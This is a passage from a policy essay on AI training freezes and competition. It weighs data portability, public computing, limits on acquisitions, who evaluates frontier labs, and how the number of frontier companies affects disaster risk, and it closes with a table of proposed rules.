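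Whether portability would help challengers depends on the type of freeze. In the earlier example, switching was $60 worth of trouble for a customer. Suppose portable data reduced that to $10. Under a ceiling, once several models were equally good, a rival that charged $2 a month less would save the customer $24 over a year, enough to justify switching at $10 but not at $60.

Under a stop order, portability might instead help the leader by lowering the cost of switching to it. Suppose a follower's customer would value the leader's better model at an extra $3 a month, or $36 over a year. That customer would stay if switching cost $60 and leave if it cost $10.

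Portability could also make AI safer. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an AI company and a business that uses its product. A business that can't easily leave has less reason to look for problems, and the AI company then has less reason to fix them. In the paper's numerical example, the chance of harm is 37% with high switching costs and no independent auditor. Lower switching costs alone reduce it to 27%, and adding strong independent audits brings it to zero. The numbers are illustrative, so the direction of the changes matters more than their size. Portability also creates a security risk, because a thief who took over an account could export years of private conversations at once.

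### Idle chips and public computing

Some ways of enforcing a freeze would increase the leaders' advantage in computing power. Lifland and colleagues suggest that a government could enforce a pause by making companies use all of their compute to serve outside customers. Auditors could check this fairly easily, but the companies with the most chips would then have to use all of them to compete for customers.

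*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes an annual cap on the compute used for inference, but not on training compute, to encourage efficiency. Adding such a cap to a training freeze could stop leading firms from flooding the market. But customers would get less service at higher prices, and companies with free allowances would profit from those prices. This trade-off seems worthwhile only if the inference itself is dangerous.

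A government could do more for challengers by renting the idle chips itself and lending them out. Rents would probably be low during a freeze. The US National Science Foundation began a small program of this kind for researchers in 2024, and California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public computing cluster. Under a ceiling, challengers could use public chips to train up to the limit, but under a stop order they could use them only for permitted work, such as safety research or running existing open-weight models.

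More organizations could train powerful models, but the government would own or control the machines and could see what ran on them, which might make public chips easier to police than private ones. The most likely abuse would be a startup borrowing cheap computing power on behalf of a large company, much as the small bidders obtained discounts for Dish.

### Limits on buying challengers

A freeze could leave new entrants short of money and cheap for leading firms to buy. Ramzanali and Wheeler describe an acquisition "spree" by OpenAI in coding, personal finance and health technology, and say Google is also buying companies to expand its applications. US merger law lets the government challenge a purchase that may substantially reduce competition, but that effect is hard to show when the target has no product. A freeze law could forbid leading firms to buy challengers until a year after training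 resumed.

Leading firms could get around a ban on acquisitions by hiring a company's staff instead of buying the company. In July 2025, Google paid about $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hired its chief executive and some of its researchers, without acquiring it. The ban would therefore need to cover large licensing deals that come with a group of employees. It shouldn't stop individual researchers from changing jobs, since followers also gain knowledge that way.

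Investors might put less money into new entrants if the leading firms, the richest buyers, couldn't acquire them. Such a rule could also reduce safety, because a bankrupt lab may have a dangerous model and nobody left to guard it. An exception could let a leading firm take over a failing lab's weights for safekeeping when no other qualified buyer came forward.

### Who decides

All these rules depend on someone to set thresholds, grade tests and grant exceptions. If the leading firms chose or paid that person, they could regain much of the advantage the rules took away.

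Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded independent evaluators, and the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. But people disagree about who counts as independent. In a post quoted in *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* (Hendrix, 2026), David Sacks said that METR, which has studied Anthropic's research from the inside, was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". He also objected to having the same evaluators police competitors that weren't at the frontier.

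The bills in Congress differ on who would evaluate the companies. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside them. The revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organizations, as would the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Government evaluators have no obligations to the labs, but they may know less about the models, and a president could put pressure on them. Lifland and colleagues would average the judgments of several outside assessors, giving each assessor the same weight for every company, so that a single friendly assessor would have less influence.

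There is good evidence that it matters who pays an auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund, and spot-checked their work. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. AI evaluators could work under the same arrangement.

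The money could come from general taxation or, as Christoph suggests, from permit auctions. But if the agency that spends the auction money also decides how many permits to sell, it has a reason to allow more training.

A numerical limit also leaves a regulator less room for favoritism. Lifland and colleagues point out that a limit on compute applies to all frontier companies equally, while an estimate of a company's risk depends on an assessor's judgment, and bias is hard to prove. Companies could still cheat, so Larsen and Dean would have them log every job on their chips and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. They worry mainly that companies could use chips outside the company or label capabilities research as something else. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat.

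In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes giving the decision to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of labs and governments. Its members would presumably have no stake in any lab. But they would need experts to explain the technology, and companies could try to influence the choice of experts. An assembly might also be too slow for individual permits, though it could set the conditions for ending a freeze.

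The regulator should publish each exemption with its reasons, so that competitors can ask for the same treatment or object. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, complains that the Trump administration has not released its framework for approving AI models, so outsiders can't tell which models it covers. A leading firm that talks to officials every week can find out, while a new entrant may have to guess. The regulator would have to leave out details that might help someone misuse a model, and companies would probably ask it to leave out much more.

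### Spreading the benefit without spreading the danger

Catch-up allowances, reserved permits and public computing would help challengers by giving more companies powerful models. A freeze is supposed to reduce the danger from such models, so these rules can work against its purpose.

The total risk of an AI disaster depends partly on the number of frontier companies. As an illustrative safety target, Lifland and colleagues imagine three such companies, each with a 1% chance per month of causing an irreversible disaster. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 30%. With six companies it is about 52%, and each would have to cut its monthly risk to about 0.5% to bring the total back to 30%. The true figures may be far lower, but doubling the number of companies would still nearly double a small risk if the new companies were as dangerous as the existing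 ones.

If lawmakers let the leading firm keep selling its model during a freeze, they have presumably judged that level of capability acceptable with good safeguards. They would then struggle to explain why a follower's equally capable and equally well-guarded model was too dangerous. The case against letting a follower catch up is stronger when it has weak security or plans to publish its weights. A regulator could let open-weight developers train up to the leader's level but require them to pass further tests before publication.

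If even the leader's current model is dangerous, sharing the leader's financial gains would be safer than sharing its capability. Profit taxes, equal access, and portable data under a ceiling would all reduce the leaders' gain without creating another frontier model, but they would do less to help a new entrant become a leader. A government that chose only these rules would accept a more concentrated market, at least for a while, in return for fewer dangerous models.

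| Rule | Advantage it would reduce | Where it would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Exemptions for small developers | Ability to spread compliance costs over many customers | Licensing |
| Catch-up allowance | A lead that rivals can't legally close | Stop order |
| Auctioned permits | Free rights based on past training | Caps on training runs or compute |
| Permits reserved for new entrants | Ability to outbid newcomers | Caps on training runs or compute |
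| Expiry date and fixed conditions | Protection that lasts longer than the safety work | Any freeze |
| Tax on profits above a baseline | Money saved on training | Any freeze, once firms make a profit |
| Windfall Clause with a lower threshold | Unusually large profits | A freeze with training permits |
| Equal access and pricing | Power over startups that need the leader's model | Stop order |
| Portable user data | Customers' stored histories and habits | Ceiling |
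| Public computing capacity | Ownership of most of the chips | Ceiling |
| Limits on acquisitions | Cash to buy weakened challengers | Stop order |
| Independent evaluators with public funding | Influence over tests and thresholds | Licensing and ceilings |
| Published exemptions | Private access to officials | Licensing |
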